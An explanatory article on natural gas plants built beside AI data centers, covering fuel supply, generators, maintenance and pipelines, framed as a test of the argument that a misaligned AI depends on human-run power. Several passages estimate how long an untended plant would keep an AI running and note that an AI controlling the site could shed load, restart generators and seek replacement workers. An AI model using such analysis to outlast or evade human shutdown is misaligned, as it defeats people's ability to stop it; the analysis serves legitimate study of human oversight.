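# Natural gas supply to on-site AI power plants and human control over AI

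## On-site gas power and the claim that AI depends on human-run electricity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centers, buildings full of computer chips that draw electricity day and night. Until recently, nearly all of that electricity came from the public grid, and data centers ran their own generators only during outages. Since 2024, developers have been building natural gas power plants beside their data centers and powering the chips directly from them, in some cases with no grid connection. Most of these projects are in the United States.

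The shift to on-site power affects an argument about how much control people would keep over a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with theirs. The argument is that computers need power and people run the power supply. This may be less reassuring if a data center makes its own power.

### The argument from electricity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published the argument in an essay responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The essay's answer is that an AI which did this would probably lose as well. The reasoning has five steps:

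1. AI systems need electricity, which an external grid supplies.
2. People run the grid's power plants. People also repair the countless parts that break, and manufacture the replacements.
3. The chips wear out too, after about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a supply chain spread across the world, with only a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in the heads of individual engineers.
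4. An AI that killed all these people would have to do their work itself. It could not be confident of succeeding without practice, and people would find it fairly easy to notice an AI practicing chip manufacture or grid maintenance.
5. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them. Killing everyone before it could replace them would therefore stake those goals on untested skills. AI Impacts calls this "suicide".

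The essay acknowledges that its conclusion applies only to AI systems with long-term goals. The conclusion also holds only until an AI has learned and tested the work, and critics add that an AI could find partial ways around the constraint sooner. Electricity matters most to this timing because chip wear would take years to disable a data center, while a power supply that failed within days of losing its workers would disable it almost at once.

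On-site gas power challenges step 1. If a data center has its own turbines and no grid connection, the people who run the grid no longer have leverage over it, but the AI may still need other people. Technicians work on the turbines, and the fuel comes through a pipeline from wells that may be hundreds of miles away, so workers along that route may simply have replaced the grid operators. However, a plant made up of many small automatic engines, on a large and well-stocked pipeline, might need less human attention than a grid does. The essay's wording does not settle whether on-site gas reduces the AI's need for people, and the answer depends on the particular machines and jobs.

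### What "behind the meter" means

An electricity meter sits where a customer's wires join the grid's. Power that the customer makes on its own side of that point is "behind the meter", whether or not the site also has a grid connection. News reports often treat the phrase as a synonym for "off-grid", which causes confusion. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, sort sites by their connection instead:

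- A *grid-supplied* site takes its power from the grid and keeps generators only as backup.
- A *grid-parallel* site can run on its own generators, on the grid, or on both together.
- An *export-only* site may sell surplus power to the grid but may not draw power from it to run the computers.
- An *off-grid* site has its own generation and no operating grid connection.

"Islanded" describes a temporary state: a grid-connected site opens a breaker and runs alone for a while.

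Grid-parallel sites differ in how much power they can import. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt (MW) data center with a 1,200 MW gas plant. If its connection lets it import 1,000 MW, the grid can carry the whole load when every generator stops, so cutting off the gas would not shut down the computers. If the connection allows only 250 MW, losing the generators means shutting down 750 MW of load or finding another source for it. An off-grid site uses no grid power, so it is the clearest test of what gas workers can do, and the original argument about grid operators fails there outright.

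### Why developers build their own plants

Data centers turn to on-site gas power mainly because connecting to the grid takes so long. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of 59 planned sites by the market intelligence firm Cleanview, found that a new data center in northern Virginia can wait as long as seven years for a connection. In Texas, large customers had requested connections for about 226 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW), up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. On-site plants can be much faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought mobile gas generators to its Colossus site in Memphis in June 2024 and had the first chips running by early September.

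On-site gas power gets AI data centers running sooner, and its extra cost is small compared with the revenue they earn. In Heatmap News' *What Data Centers Hooking Up to the Grid Means for Clean Energy* (2026), Jesse Cohen of the energy research group RMI puts the full cost of on-site gas power at $100–165 per megawatt-hour, potentially 50–100% more than grid power. For one gigawatt running all year, that implies a premium of very roughly $0.3–0.7 billion. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, so a one-month delay would lose more revenue than the premium costs in a year. Holbrook and colleagues' SemiAnalysis estimate is far higher, at up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year. The two estimates seem to measure different businesses. Thomas's is close to what a company earns by renting out chips (Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius about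 $11.6 million per megawatt a year), while the SemiAnalysis figure is what an AI developer could earn by selling the output of its models.

Many developers plan to run on their own gas plant until the utility delivers a connection, then keep the generators as backup. Holbrook and colleagues cite Colossus 1 as a site that has done this. Meta's data center in El Paso is to run off-grid on 813 small gas generators for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect the generators to its own system. Thomas reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Amazon plans a much larger gas plant in West Texas, with a capacity of up to 7.65 GW, that would start off-grid and is designed to move to grid service later. Other developers, including those behind large campuses in West Virginia and Utah, plan no grid connection at all.

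Gas plants built as a bridge to grid power may not be temporary. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that once the plants exist, it may pay to keep running them long after grid power arrives. The grid connection also changes how people could shut down the computers. Until it opens, stopping the gas is enough once any stored energy runs out. If the connection is full-sized, the site then has two power supplies, and people would have to stop both.

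### How much on-site gas power there is

Published figures for 2026 range from 2 GW to 189 GW, mostly because organizations count different things. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, adds up announced plants around the world. Its March total appears in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) and its November total in EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, a research group, counts every gas plant meant mainly for data centers, whether or not it sits behind the meter (Martos, 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). At S&P Global, DiChristopher and Staines (2026) give the size of the data centers rather than of their generators. Holbrook and colleagues include only equipment orders that bind the buyer. Cleanview counts plants in operation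 and under construction, and its latest figures are in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Enverus, an energy data company, forecasts what developers will complete (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

| Source | Date (2026) | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg (BloombergNEF data) | March | On-site gas plants at data centers, worldwide | 2 GW operating, about 114 GW planned |
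| DiChristopher and Staines (S&P Global) | May | North American data centers planning on-site power | 186 GW tracked; on-site plants to serve 22–32 GW by 2030 |
| Martos (Global Energy Monitor) | August | US gas plants meant mainly for data centers | 189 GW in development, including 16.9 GW under construction |
| Haubert (Enverus) | August | US data center demand served behind the meter, 2026–30 | 22.5 GW |
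| Holbrook and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | September | Binding orders; US computing load already served | 75 GW ordered; about 3 GW of load by year-end |
| EconoTimes (BloombergNEF data) | November | Announced gas plants alongside data centers, worldwide | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the US |
| Newsroom America (Cleanview data) | November | US behind-the-meter gas plants at data centers | 4.9 GW operating, 15.8 GW under construction, over 115 GW planned |

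The large totals are a poor guide to what will be built. BloombergNEF does not offer its total as a forecast, and Fortune (2026) notes that the rush has produced "phantom projects." More than half of the data center projects that Martos tracks have not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines. The two forecasts of completed projects, made separately, are much lower and fairly close to each other. They imply that on-site plants will serve between a quarter and a little over a third of new data center capacity through 2030, so most new data centers would still depend on the grid in the way AI Impacts described.

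The 75 GW of binding orders is harder to reconcile with those forecasts. Spare capacity explains part of the difference, because developers install more generation than they use so that some machines can be out for repair. Enverus expects 25.5 GW of industrial demand to require 31.6 GW of generation. Spare machines probably also explain much of the gap between the 4.9 GW of plant that Cleanview counts as operating and the 3 GW of computing load in the SemiAnalysis figures. But spare capacity in that proportion would not raise 22.5 GW to 75 GW. Some of the ordered machines will presumably start up after 2030, and some belong to projects that will fail. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market for turbines from failed projects.

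On-site power capacity is nevertheless growing fast. In mid-2026 Cleanview found about 2 GW operating at four sites, three quarters of it xAI's. By October that capacity had nearly doubled (Thomas, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, 2026). The next sites include some that will run the most capable models. In November Texas permitted a 2,582 MW plant with 620 gas engines for an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County (Thomas, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, 2026). A share of about a third could matter more than its size suggests if it includes the computers a dangerous AI would be most likely to run on.

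### From the well to the generator

More than 80% of announced on-site generation would use natural gas, according to DiChristopher and Staines. Small gathering pipes carry the gas from wells to a processing plant, which removes water, heavier hydrocarbons and other impurities. The gas then enters a long-distance pipeline. Friction lowers its pressure, so compressor stations raise it again, while gas controllers monitor and adjust the flow from a control room that may be in another state. Near the data center, the gas leaves the main line through a lateral, a branch pipeline that serves one customer or a few. A metering station measures the gas and sets its pressure before it enters the generators, which may be turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. Some sites start up before their lateral is ready and bring in compressed gas by truck.

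How much gas a plant needs follows from three numbers:

**gas per day = power × 24 hours × heat rate ÷ heating value**

A one-gigawatt plant with good gas engines uses about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day (MMcf/d) at full output. A good gas engine uses around 8,500 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel energy to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity, a figure called its heat rate. US pipeline gas has a heating value, or energy content, of roughly 1,035 Btu per cubic foot. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the plant uses 1,000,000 × 24 × 8,500 ÷ 1,035 cubic feet a day, or about 197 MMcf/d. With less efficient turbines that have a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it would need about 230 MMcf/d.

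A real contract gives a similar figure. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has agreed to carry an initial 150 MMcf/d to Nexus Hubbard, a campus under development in Central Texas. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that this is enough for about 750 MW of the engines the developer has ordered, or 200 MMcf/d per gigawatt. Running the formula backward gives a heat rate of about 8,600, or an efficiency near 40%, which is typical for these engines. Because the 750 MW is itself an estimate, this only checks that the figures are consistent. The formula can also identify plans that exceed their contracted fuel supply. Nexus Hubbard's pending air permit covers 5,230 MW of generators, about seven times what the contracted gas could run.

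OpenAI's Shackelford County plant would use around 500 million cubic feet of gas a day at full output. Any gas stored on site would not last long at that rate, so new gas has to arrive as fast as the engines burn it, and a prolonged failure anywhere upstream could cut power to the computers.

### Dependence and leverage

*Dependence* is the AI's need for human work to keep a link running, and *leverage* is people's practical power to stop it. The two often go together, but a link can involve much more of one than the other. A valve on a lateral may need almost no attention from month to month, yet one person can close it, which gives that person some leverage over an AI that hardly depends on their work. A gas field with thousands of wells needs crews all the time, but no small group of them could shut off the whole field.

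The AI Impacts argument is about machines' dependence on humans, and considers what would happen to the machines if everyone were gone at once. That dependence could deter an AI from killing everyone, but it does not show that living people could switch off an AI that was working against them. For that they would need leverage, which requires more than dependence. They would have to know there is a reason to stop their part of the gas supply, be willing to stop it, and keep it stopped while an employer, a rival supplier or the AI itself tries to restore it.

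Three questions apply to each link between the gas well and the chips: how long it would keep working if nobody operated or repaired it, who can stop it and whether they are few enough to act together, making the link a real chokepoint, and whether they would stop it. Maintenance schedules and accident records can help largely answer the first two. Willingness is harder to judge from such documents, because a technician who could close a valve in a minute may work beside it for years without learning of any reason to do so.

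## The power plant at the data center: machines, staff and maintenance

The generators are the last link between the gas well and the chips. A modern gas plant starts, regulates and protects its machines automatically, so its technicians spend most of their time servicing and repairing them. If all the technicians left, a plant with 20% spare capacity would probably carry its full load for five days to three and a half weeks, and part of it for some time after that.

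### How the machines turn gas into power

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a shaft connected to a generator. The largest, called heavy-duty turbines, are often part of a "combined cycle", in which the exhaust boils water and the steam drives a second turbine. This converts more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but the staff must also look after a boiler and a steam system. Smaller turbines usually run without the steam stage. Some are aeroderivatives, which are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Others are industrial turbines, which run cooler and cost less to service.

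A reciprocating engine works like a car engine, with gas burning in cylinders and pushing pistons. It has more moving parts than a turbine but copes better with dust, heat and impure fuel. In a fuel cell, oxygen from the air passes through a ceramic layer as charged particles and combines with hydrogen from the gas, which produces an electric current without burning anything. Bloom Energy holds nearly all the fuel cell orders for on-site data center power.

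*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis report, compares these machines in detail. The table combines its figures with unit sizes from Holbrook and colleagues.

| Machine | Power per unit | Cold start to full power | Main work for operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | About 400 MW, plus steam turbine | 30 minutes or more | Running the steam system; keeping a large reserve |
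| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | Infrequent but disruptive overhauls |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | About 20 minutes | Infrequent overhauls, at lower cost |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | About 10 minutes | Regular servicing |
| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | About 10 minutes | Regular servicing of very many units |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | Bloom does not advertise it | Replacing cell stacks every 5–6 years |

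The power plant at OpenAI's Shackelford County campus will use more than five hundred small engines, Jenbacher J624s of 4.25 MW each, within the permitted 620. Pandey and colleagues put the plant at 2.3 GW for 1.4 GW of computers. Most of the extra capacity is for running cooling and other equipment at peak demand, and only 10–17% is a reserve against breakdowns. One failed engine removes less than 0.2% of the plant's capacity, whereas in their example of a 200 MW site with nine 30 MW turbines, one failure removes a ninth. A large fleet of engines loses power gradually as machines break down, but the staff have hundreds of machines to service.

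### Running without a grid

US electricity alternates at 60 cycles per second, and this frequency stays steady only while generation matches demand. If demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If the frequency falls too far, protective devices disconnect equipment. The inertia of the spinning generators slows these changes. A grid combines the inertia of thousands of machines, while an off-grid plant has only that of its own.

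An off-grid plant must also supply its own fault current, the surge that flows into a short circuit and trips a circuit breaker. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a fault, according to Holbrook and colleagues, but the electronics in batteries and fuel cells limit them to roughly 1.2 to 2 times. A site that relied only on batteries and fuel cells could therefore fail to isolate short circuits. Some developers add machines solely to steady the system. VoltaGrid, the power contractor at Shackelford, pairs its engines with synchronous condensers, which are generators that spin freely, connected to no engine or mechanical load. Flywheels can also supply real power for 5–30 seconds.

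AI training makes the balancing harder. Thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, so the whole site's power demand can rise and fall within a fraction of a second. Elon Musk said in a 2024 interview, quoted in a Tesla presentation (2025), that the swings at xAI's Colossus 1 reached 10–20 MW several times a second. Gas turbines cannot follow changes that fast. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) estimates that turbines can change their output by about 10–15% of load per minute. Engines can change theirs by more than 100% per minute, which is still too slow for swings that last less than a second.

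Such swings can also damage the machines. A turbine's shaft twists slightly under load, and if the power swings match the shaft's natural twisting frequency, the twisting grows and wears out the metal. *DC-TORQ* (2026) gives a method for calculating this risk, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that badly timed swings can break turbine generators. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that cranks have broken off small gas engines at data centers, and that turbines at Colossus developed cracks. Only one person described the cracks, but Holbrook and colleagues also connect the swings at Colossus 1 with this kind of shaft wear.

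xAI responded by installing batteries, the first phase of 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks. Lithium-ion batteries react in about a tenth of a second, so they can absorb the peaks and fill the dips while the turbines run more steadily. The computers can also smooth their own demand. NVIDIA sells power supplies with built-in energy storage that can cut peak demand by up to 30%, and some of its chips accept limits on how quickly their power use may change.

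The batteries and their controls add to the equipment that has to keep working when nobody is there. However, whoever runs the computers decides how hard their power demand is to meet. An AI running them could make an unattended plant's generators last longer by stopping training and giving the chips steadier work.

### The maintenance calendar

Engine and turbine makers schedule maintenance by running hours. Holbrook and colleagues assume that a generator in continuous use runs 8,000 hours a year. The engine overhaul intervals in the table below are also theirs, and the short service interval comes from Pandey and colleagues. The turbine intervals are typical values for aeroderivatives burning natural gas.

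| Running hours | Time at 8,000 hours a year | Work |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 3 months | Minor engine service, typically oil, filters, spark plugs and valve checks |
| 20,000 | 2.5 years | Caterpillar engine: overhaul of the top end, mainly the cylinder heads |
| About 25,000 | 3 years | Aeroderivative turbine: inspection and repair of the hot section |
| About 50,000 | 6 years | Aeroderivative turbine: full overhaul |
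| 60,000–80,000 | 7.5–10 years | Caterpillar or Jenbacher engine: major overhaul |

A large fleet of engines needs frequent maintenance even though each engine needs little. With 500 engines, a service every 2,000 hours comes to about 2,000 services a year, or almost 40 a week. On Caterpillar's schedule, technicians would also do about 200 top-end overhauls and 50 major overhauls a year. A new plant would not need its first major overhauls for years, so if it were abandoned, it would miss oil changes long before it missed any larger work.

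Turbines need maintenance less often than engines, but servicing one takes a large block of power out of service. To shorten the outage, some vendors swap the turbine's whole core for a reconditioned one and overhaul the old core elsewhere. Mixing different machines adds to the maintenance work. At Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, the pipeline company Williams combined three models of turbine with a fleet of Caterpillar engines to serve a 200 MW load, so the staff need parts and skills for four kinds of machine. Pandey and colleagues interpret this mix as a sign that Williams put speed ahead of standardized maintenance.

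### Who does the work

A 500-engine plant probably needs between 40 and 100 permanent staff, a rough estimate based on assumed working times. If a minor service takes two technicians a day, the plant's 40 weekly services would keep about 16 people busy. Breakdowns would occupy perhaps another 17 to 27 if one person worked on each failed engine for as long as it was out of service, using the failure and repair times discussed below. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes at least four people. The rest are overhaul crews and supervisors, and a plant that sends its overhauls to outside workshops would need fewer people on site. Construction crews are much larger, but they leave when the plant is finished. The 1,875 MW Guernsey gas plant in Ohio had close to 1,000 construction workers at its peak.

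Many of the permanent staff do not work for the AI company. Three arrangements are common:

- **A power contractor runs the plant.** VoltaGrid holds the Shackelford permit, and it sells electricity under long-term contracts that guarantee capacity and uptime. Contractors of this kind buy, operate and maintain the generators much as a utility would.
- **The manufacturer looks after its own machines.** Bloom Energy does most of the installation, operation and maintenance of its fuel cells with staff whom it hires and trains. Enchanted Rock, which builds 0.5 MW engine sets, has a similar model.
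- **The AI company builds the plant but rents or shares the machines.** xAI built its own power plant for Colossus 2 but rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that a joint venture, 50.1% owned by Solaris, was to own about 900 MW of turbines for xAI.

Outside employers have leverage because they could withdraw their staff against the data center owner's wishes. But their contracts penalize them for lost power, so their managers would have a strong reason to send replacements if workers left. Replacements may be scarce, though. In *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by the law firm Troutman, Whitney Switzer, who runs the data center consultancy Sorellis, warns that developers could struggle to find the skilled technicians they need.

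Plant operators can deliberately shut down the generators in minutes, leaving an off-grid site with only its batteries, which typically last two to four hours. If the technicians walked out instead, the generators would keep running until too few still worked to power the site.

### How long a plant would run untended

A simple model gives a first estimate of that time. Suppose that every generator has the same constant chance of failing in any hour, and that a generator which fails stays out of service. If the mean time to failure is M hours, the share still working after t hours is e^(−t/M). A plant that starts with spare capacity s, as a fraction of its load, can no longer carry the full load once (1 + s) × e^(−t/M) falls below 1. Solving for t gives:

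**untended running time = M × ln(1 + s)**

For a plant with 20% spare capacity, ln(1.2) is about 0.18, so it lasts for 18% of the mean time to failure.

Published failure rates vary widely. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, recommend a mean time to failure of 2,300 hours for gas engines above 0.8 MW and 3,250 hours for turbines above 5 MW. Their engine figure is based on limited data, about 36 engine-years of records from 2000–2002 on engines of up to 3 MW that ran only about 40% of the time. In the source of those records, Energy and Environmental Analysis' *Distributed Generation Operational Reliability and Availability Database* (2004), individual engines of this size averaged from 263 to 14,755 hours between forced outages.

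*Multi-scale digital twins & AI analytics for lifecycle insights* (Whittaker, Brighenti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company that makes Jenbacher engines, gives a newer and much lower figure of about 600 hours between failures for a fleet of generators. Repairs in that fleet took 5.4 hours on average, compared with 32.5 hours in the older records, so the newer figure probably includes many brief stops and the two may conflict less than they seem to. In both cases, failures put an engine out of action for only about 1% of the time.

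| Mean time to failure | Full load, 10% spare | Full load, 20% spare | Half load, 20% spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours (newer engine fleet) | 2 days | 5 days | 22 days |
| 1,500 hours (illustrative middle value) | 6 days | 11 days | 55 days |
| 2,300 hours (engines above 0.8 MW) | 9 days | 17 days | 84 days |
| 3,250 hours (turbines above 5 MW) | 13 days | 25 days | 119 days |

The last column shows how long the plant could still supply half its original load. The site can keep running on less than full load, because whoever controls the computers can switch some of them off as generators fail. An AI running there would lose computing power gradually and could choose which work to stop first.

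Several things the model leaves out would shorten these times:

- **Missed servicing.** After 2,000 running hours, or 83 days, every engine still running would have missed at least one service. Marqusee and Stringer show how much upkeep can matter: well-maintained diesel backup generators run for about 1,100 hours between failures, while a poorly maintained group in Hong Kong averaged 61. Those were different machines with long-standing neglect, so gas engines would not deteriorate that far after one missed oil change. Even so, the half-load figures of 84 and 119 days are probably too long.
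- **Shared equipment.** A fault in the controls, switchgear or cooling can stop many generators at once. In nearly every group of machines that Energy and Environmental Analysis studied, other subsystems caused more forced outages than the engine or turbine itself. If an off-grid plant stops completely, it also has no outside power with which to restart.
- **Machines already out of service.** Part of the spare capacity exists to cover maintenance, so some of it would be missing on the day the staff left.

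Other factors left out of the calculation would lengthen the times. Many brief stops may need only a remote restart, which an AI with access to the controls could perform. Cool weather would also help, because much of the capacity at Shackelford is for cooling. If cooling and other equipment added only 20% to the computers' demand instead of 40–50%, the plant would have 37% spare capacity and could carry the full load for about 30 days at 2,300 hours between failures. Keeping the spare engines off until needed would extend the time only from 17 days to 19.

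Chance matters more in a plant with only a few large machines. The nine-turbine example needs seven turbines to meet its 200 MW load, so it falls short at the third failure. If each turbine averages 3,250 hours between failures, and both spares work and stay off until needed, the third failure would come after 58 days on average, but it has a one-in-five chance of coming within a month. Chance affects staffed plants too. Whittaker and colleagues simulated a plant with two more generators than it needed and found a 30% chance that it would miss 99.9% availability over a year, even with repairs.

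A reasonable estimate is that a plant with 20% spare capacity could run at full load for one to three weeks after a walkout, though a major shared fault could end this on any day. An AI would have that long to find other technicians, human or robotic, so a walkout would work too slowly to serve as an off switch, although it would still matter far sooner than chip wear.

### Parts, contracts and manufacturers

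A long wait for service or parts can keep any generator out of action. Fuel cells had the lowest availability in the records that Energy and Environmental Analysis collected, running or ready to run 77% of the time on average, largely because several units waited months for service or replacement parts. These were early models of under 0.2 MW, so the figure is weak evidence of how reliable Bloom's current machines are. A plant made of identical engines is partly protected from such delays, because a few kinds of spare part fit every engine and technicians can take parts from failed ones.

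Service contracts do not guarantee help in an emergency. Marqusee and Stringer note that some contracts limit the situations in which staff will respond and how soon they must arrive. For a long grid outage, they advise planners to consider assuming that a failed generator stays broken until the outage ends, since people and parts may be unavailable. The untended-plant model uses the same assumption.

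Manufacturers also monitor many of their machines remotely. More than 13,000 Jenbacher and related engines send data to myplant, the manufacturer's monitoring system, which helps its engineers diagnose faults and set service intervals. Monitoring can reduce unnecessary visits and help technicians bring the right part, but a person still has to install it. The manufacturer also receives data from plants that other companies own and run, so its engineers might notice if servicing suddenly stopped.

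Turbines depend on a particularly small group of suppliers. Their blades have to withstand extreme heat and speed, so manufacturers make them from special nickel alloys and often grow each blade as a single crystal. Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters dominate Western production, and they also supply jet engine makers. Some of the metals they use are scarce, such as yttrium, which China has placed under export controls. Piston engines run cooler and consist mostly of iron, steel and aluminum, with special alloys only in the hottest parts. More companies make them, too. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers, many of them engine makers, that each have several hundred megawatts of off-grid data center orders.

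The four blade makers could therefore become a slow-acting chokepoint for turbines. A new aeroderivative turbine can run for about three years before its first scheduled hot-section repair, and its owner may already have a spare core by then. Stopping the supply of blades would limit how long a fleet of turbines could last and how fast it could grow. Whether a plant was still running next month would depend partly on its own technicians.

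## Pipelines, compressor stations and stored gas

Even a well-maintained plant stops when its gas supply stops. The pipelines that supply it need little daily attention, because buried pipe usually goes years between repairs and most compressor stations run with nobody on site. A long pipeline also holds enough gas to run a large plant for several hours, but most of that gas is upstream of the data center's own branch line. If the plant has no stored fuel, a few people could stop it within about an hour by closing the branch line, without cutting off anyone else.

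### How gas moves through a pipeline

Gas flows from high pressure to low, and it loses pressure both to friction and to customers who draw gas from the line. For a long, level pipe with a steady flow, the relation is approximately:

**flow = k × √[(p₁² − p₂²) × D⁵ ÷ L]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the two ends, D is the inner diameter, L is the length, and k depends on the gas and the roughness of the pipe. Diameter matters most. A pipe twice as wide carries more than five times as much gas, while one four times as long carries half as much.

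According to INGAA's *Operations*, a guide from the trade association of US interstate pipelines, compressor stations are about 40–100 miles apart, and the gas travels at 10–20 miles per hour. At that speed, gas from a well 500 miles away takes one to two days to arrive.

*Natural Gas Compressor Stations on the Interstate Pipeline Network*, a 2007 report from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), describes what happens inside a station. Scrubbers and filters remove liquids and dust. Compressors then raise the pressure by an average of 250 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 17 bar. Compression heats the gas, so fans cool it before it returns to the main line. The average station has about four compressors, which usually work side by side, and a computer runs only as many as the flow requires.

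### What happens when a station stops

A stopped compressor station usually reduces a pipeline's capacity without cutting off the flow. Suppose a single pipe has evenly spaced stations that each receive gas at the same low pressure and send it on at the same high pressure. If one stops and the gas bypasses it, the station before it has to push the gas twice as far. The length L in the flow formula doubles, so capacity falls to 1/√2, or 71%, of its original value.

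A pipeline that had lost nearly all its compressor stations could still carry some gas. If only the first station on a line of ten equal sections still worked, the line could carry 1/√10, or 32%, of its full capacity. Greenblatt (2015), in *Opportunities for Efficiency Improvements in the U.S. Natural Gas Transmission, Storage and Distribution System*, calculated an average capacity of 840 million cubic feet per day for about 530 US pipelines. About a third of that would still be more than a one-gigawatt plant burns. Whether the plant received enough gas would depend on how much other customers took and whose contracts had priority.

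A partial loss can still be serious on a large pipeline. Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. natural gas pipelines vulnerable to electric outages* summarizes research by Sean Smillie and colleagues, who modeled gas flow through real pipelines and found that losing power at one compressor station could force more than two gigawatts of gas-fired generation to shut down. The simple formula gives a similar result. A 29% loss on a line carrying 1,500 MMcf/d is about 435 MMcf/d, roughly the fuel for two one-gigawatt plants.

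Several things limit the loss. A station with four compressors can lose one and keep most of its output. Greenblatt notes that many major pipelines are also "looped", with two or more pipes running in parallel. Stations upstream may be able to raise their pressure if the federal safety regulator grants a waiver, and crews can build a temporary bypass around a station that will not restart, according to the American Gas Association (2022). The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that customers affected by gas interruptions usually still received some gas.

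### Gas-driven and electric compressors

Most compressors burn gas from the pipeline they serve, so they need neither fuel deliveries nor a large electricity supply. ICF's *Impact of Electrifying Natural Gas Transmission Compression* (2024), a consultancy report for the pipeline industry, describes a gas turbine compressor that would normally move 293 million cubic feet of gas a day. Its power and heat rate imply that it would burn about 1.6 million cubic feet a day, or 0.5% of the gas it moves. Four or five such stations in a row would use 2–3% of the gas, which matches the average in INGAA's *Interstate Natural Gas Pipeline Efficiency* (2010).

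Gas-driven stations still need some electricity for controls, lighting and cooling fans, but they typically have enough backup power on site to run them. Electric compressors are usually too large for on-site backup, according to Carnegie Mellon University, so a grid outage can stop every electric compressor at a station. An "off-grid" data center may therefore still depend on the grid to power a compressor hundreds of miles away.

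Estimates of the electric share vary with whether researchers count stations, compressors or horsepower. Smillie and colleagues classed about 10% of nearly 1,500 stations as electric, based on data from 2008 to 2020. Greenblatt, using somewhat older data, puts electric drives at 2.4% of compressors but about 5% of total horsepower, because electric motors tend to be larger than gas engines.

Even if only a small share of compressor stations nationally are electric, they can affect many pipeline routes. A 500-mile route with stations every 75 miles has about six of them. If one station in ten were electric and the electric ones were spread at random, the route would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one. Electric stations cluster in California, the Midwest, the Gulf Coast and the East, and on certain large pipelines, so the risk for a particular data center could be much higher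 or lower.

Electric motors need less maintenance than gas engines or turbines, which gives pipeline companies a reason to install them. ICF compared three ways of replacing old compressors at a station in Pennsylvania:

| Drive | Cost to build | Annual operating cost, excluding fuel and power | Energy source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | $24.7 million | $0.77 million | Pipeline gas |
| Electric motor | $27.8 million | $0.42 million | Grid |
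| Both | $34.6 million | $0.45 million | Either |

Switching to electric motors reduces dependence on mechanics but adds dependence on grid operators. A dual drive avoids most of the added dependence but costs about $7 million more to build than the electric version.

### Gas stored in the pipe

*Line pack* is the gas held under pressure inside a pipeline. When more gas leaves the line than enters it, the line pack makes up the difference, and the pressure falls until it is too low to serve customers. How long this takes depends on the size of the pipe and how far the pressure can fall.

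Consider 100 km of 36-inch pipe whose average pressure falls from 60 to 40 bar. Assume that no gas enters, that one power plant is the only customer, and that the gas stays at 15°C. The amount released is:

**gas released = pipe volume ÷ pₛ × (p₁ ÷ Z₁ − p₂ ÷ Z₂)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pressures before and after, and pₛ is the standard pressure at which the industry measures gas, about 1.016 bar. Z is the compressibility factor, which corrects for gas under pressure taking up less room than the ideal gas law predicts. Reasonable values of Z for pipeline gas are 0.87 at 60 bar and 0.91 at 40 bar.

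1. With walls half an inch thick, the pipe has an inner diameter of 0.889 m and a cross-section of 0.621 m². Its volume over 100 km is about 62,100 m³.
2. At 60 bar, each cubic meter of pipe holds 60 ÷ (0.87 × 1.016), or 67.9 m³, of gas measured at standard pressure. At 40 bar it holds 40 ÷ (0.91 × 1.016), or 43.3 m³. The difference is 24.6 m³.
3. Multiplying 62,100 by 24.6 gives about 1.53 million m³, or 54 million cubic feet.
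4. A one-gigawatt plant with good engines burns 197 MMcf/d, so this would last about 6.6 hours. Less efficient turbines burning 230 MMcf/d would use it in 5.6 hours.

An engine plant might be able to drain the pipe further. Greenblatt gives typical fuel pressures of about 40 psi (3 bar) for engines and 400 psi (28 bar) for turbines. If the pressure could fall to 10 bar, the same pipe would release about 127 million cubic feet, enough to run the engines for 15 hours. Turbines would need extra compressors at the site to use the last of that gas.

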